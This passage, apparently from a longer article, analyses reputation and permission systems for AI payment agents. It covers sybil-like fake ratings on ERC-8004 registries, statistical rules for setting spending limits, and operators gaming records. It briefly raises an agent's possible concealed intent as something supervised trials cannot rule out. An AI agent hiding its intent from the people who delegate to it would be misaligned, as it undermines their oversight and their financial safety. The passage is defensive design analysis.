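Researchers know more about how ERC-8004 works in practice, because anyone can read its registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. Operators had registered 173,473 agents. Most registrations were placeholders, and only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid description that listed a service.

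The ratings were hard to compare. Reviewers could enter almost any number and choose their own tags, so revenue in dollars appeared in the same field as marks out of 100. Under the tag "review" alone, some reviewers seem to have used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100. The lack of limits also makes sabotage easy. One agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, which a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced to zero.

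At least 98.7 per cent of the ratings on each blockchain included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 per cent of reviewers had made any payment of the kind customers typically use for these agents. Some of the others may have tried a free service or paid in another way, but readers cannot check this from the registry.

The researchers looked for false identities by tracing the wallet that first sent money to each reviewer. Reviewers who shared a funder made up 73.5 per cent of all reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 per cent on Base. The largest groups also gave the same scores and tags as they moved from agent to agent, which looks automated. A shared funder alone doesn't prove fraud, since a company could pay the fees of many genuine customers.

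Removing the suspicious ratings would have left 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 per cent of rated agents with no ratings. Among the agents that kept some, the suspicious ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so promotion can't explain all of them. The sums involved were still small. On Base, the median agent in the payment data had received $0.70, although that was 259 times the cost of a rating.

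*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found a positive association between an agent's blockchain activity and its adjusted reputation, so the data may have some value. But it found little sign that agents systematically rated other agents.

An earlier version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard required an agent to sign an authorisation when it accepted a task, and only customers with an authorisation could rate it. This would have kept out strangers, but an operator could still have authorised fake customers of its own, and the text acknowledges that such attacks remained possible. The contracts now in use do not require this authorisation and prevent only an agent's owner and operators from rating it.

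ERC-8004 also has a registry for independent checks of agents' work, which could have supplied better evidence. But *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) left the registry out because it contained so little data, and the study of three blockchains found no working version as of mid-May.

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends fixed scales for each tag, medians instead of means, limits on each funder's influence, and ratings that refer to a real payment or task. These changes would make manipulation more expensive. Proof of payment shows only that money moved, though, and an operator can pay its own agent from a second wallet and lose just the fees. The issuer field would show whether the payment came from an independent customer.

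### Three ways to choose a payments agent

Even with a good record, the company needs a rule for turning it into a decision. Suppose it is considering agents A and B and a newcomer that matches B on summaries and calendar tasks but has made only one payment. The company accepts an expected loss of at most £5 on each payment. To be cautious, it assumes that it would lose the whole sum if a payment went wrong.

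| | Agent A | Agent B | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payments | 12 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 1 |
| Weighted sum | 78.5 | 95.0 | 97.5 |
| Lower bound for payments | 39% | 78% | 5% |
| Largest payment allowed | £8 | £23 | £5 |

The weighted sum gives payments half the weight, and summaries and calendar tasks a quarter each. This ranks B above A, but it ranks the newcomer above both because a sum of success rates doesn't depend on the number of trials.

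A *minimum threshold* requires an agent to reach a certain standard in each dimension that matters. If the company wants to be 95 per cent confident that an agent gets at least 90 per cent of payments right, none of the three qualifies. A's record puts its true success rate below about 78 per cent, so it isn't good enough. B's rate could be anywhere from 78 to over 99 per cent, so the company doesn't yet know whether B is good enough. The rule should therefore allow a result of "unknown" as well as "pass" and "fail".

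Thresholds stop an agent from compensating for bad payments with good summaries, but they become too strict if there are many. An agent with a 95 per cent chance of passing each of ten independent thresholds has only a 60 per cent chance of passing them all.

The third rule limits the *expected loss*. It works like the cap based on the rule of three, but it uses the lower bound for the agent's success rate, so it also covers records with failures:

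largest payment = £5 / (1 − lower bound)

For B, this is £5 / 0.22, or about £23. Under this rule, a buyer who lacks evidence about an agent can still allow it a small amount instead of rejecting it. *AgentValve* warns that a buyer who bases a payment decision directly on a global score may risk any amount, because the reputation system does not limit the payment.

The company can then give B more trials, in which B pays invoices of up to £23 alone and prepares larger ones for the accountant to approve before any money leaves. The accountant counts a prepared payment as correct only if it needed no changes. If the next 26 are all correct, B will have made one error in 46, which is just enough to meet the 90 per cent requirement and raise its limit to about £50. Even if B had made all 26 payments alone and lost the money each time, the company would have lost only about £600.

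B may well need more than 26. If its true success rate is 95 per cent, it has only a 26 per cent chance of getting that many right in a row. If it makes one more error, it needs 61 payments in total to qualify. The company should also decide in advance when to review the results. If it recalculates after every payment and stops as soon as B passes, a poor agent gets many chances to pass by luck.

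Another option is a deposit that the company keeps if something goes wrong. *AgentReputation* suggests asking for a larger one when the evidence is weak. A £500 deposit would cover any invoice in B's current range, provided the company noticed the first loss before B made another payment. However, Hu and Rong note that deposits may favour wealthy agents.

Expected loss works well for errors, which the company can count and price, but less well for concealed intent, because nobody knows how likely that is. A sensible system would apply thresholds for identity and evidence of misconduct, then use expected loss to set the size of the permission. B's entry for purpose is still "unknown", and 26 payments made under an accountant's supervision won't change that, so the company should raise the limit gradually even if B makes no more mistakes.

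### Cost, privacy and manipulation

Software can fill in many of the fields, including the agent's version, its permissions and the time of each job. Checking the work is the expensive part. If an accountant spends five minutes checking each payment, at a cost of £4, 26 more trials cost £104. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of invoices to pay, but not for someone who wants to book one train ticket. For this reason, *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that short, predictable tasks with little at stake should skip elaborate procedures. Customers who trust one another's checks can also share entries to split the cost.

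People will disagree about where one domain ends and another begins. A refund in euros might count as a payment, as customer service or as foreign exchange. *TrustFlow* avoids fixed boundaries by placing work in a continuous space of topics, but this had no clear advantage in its test. When the system could read the content of every interaction, fixed domains scored 74 per cent and the two continuous versions scored 68 and 72 per cent. The continuous approach was more useful when the content of most interactions was hidden.

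A simpler solution is to record facts about each job, such as the amount, the currency and whether the recipient was new. Each company can then group the jobs to match its own work, but it should choose the groups before looking at the results. If an operator can try 20 separate groupings, an agent just below the required standard has up to a 64 per cent chance of passing in at least one by luck.

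Detailed records also create a privacy problem, because a list of payments reveals a company's suppliers and prices. The company could publish only the number of successes and failures in each range of amounts, but a range with few payments may still reveal who a customer is. Adding random noise to the counts protects customers but makes the counts less accurate, especially in small records. An error of three successes hardly matters in two thousand jobs, but it could turn B's 19 correct payments into 16.

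An agent can also use a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that a calculation on private data is correct without revealing the data. A company could use one to prove that 19 of its 20 recorded payments passed a check. But the proof can't show that the payments were real or that the company recorded every failure, so readers still need to trust whoever collected the data.

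Operators will try to manipulate every field that affects their income. They can declare a new version after a run of failures, describe a lost transfer as a minor error, or choose a lenient checker. Linking each version to the previous one makes the earlier failures visible, and recording losses in money makes them harder to understate. *AgentReputation* suggests choosing checkers at random and having others repeat their work when the stakes are high. This makes collusion harder, but an operator who controls many of the available checkers could still manage it. Although operators can falsify added fields too, investigators have more chances to notice entries that don't match.

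Finally, readers may still collapse the record into one number. Some formats make this easy. For example, IETF's *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), the June version of Hood's draft, makes the breakdown of a score optional. People also tend to average what they know about a system's parts, so showing a busy manager ten fields for each of twenty domains would probably not help.

Software can find the entries in the file that match the job, apply the company's rule and show the manager only the result: "B may pay up to £23 alone. Larger payments need approval. Evidence about intent: unknown." The manager can't mistakenly average B's payments with its summaries, because the summaries aren't on the screen. An auditor who disagrees with the £23 limit can open the file and see the 20 payments behind it.
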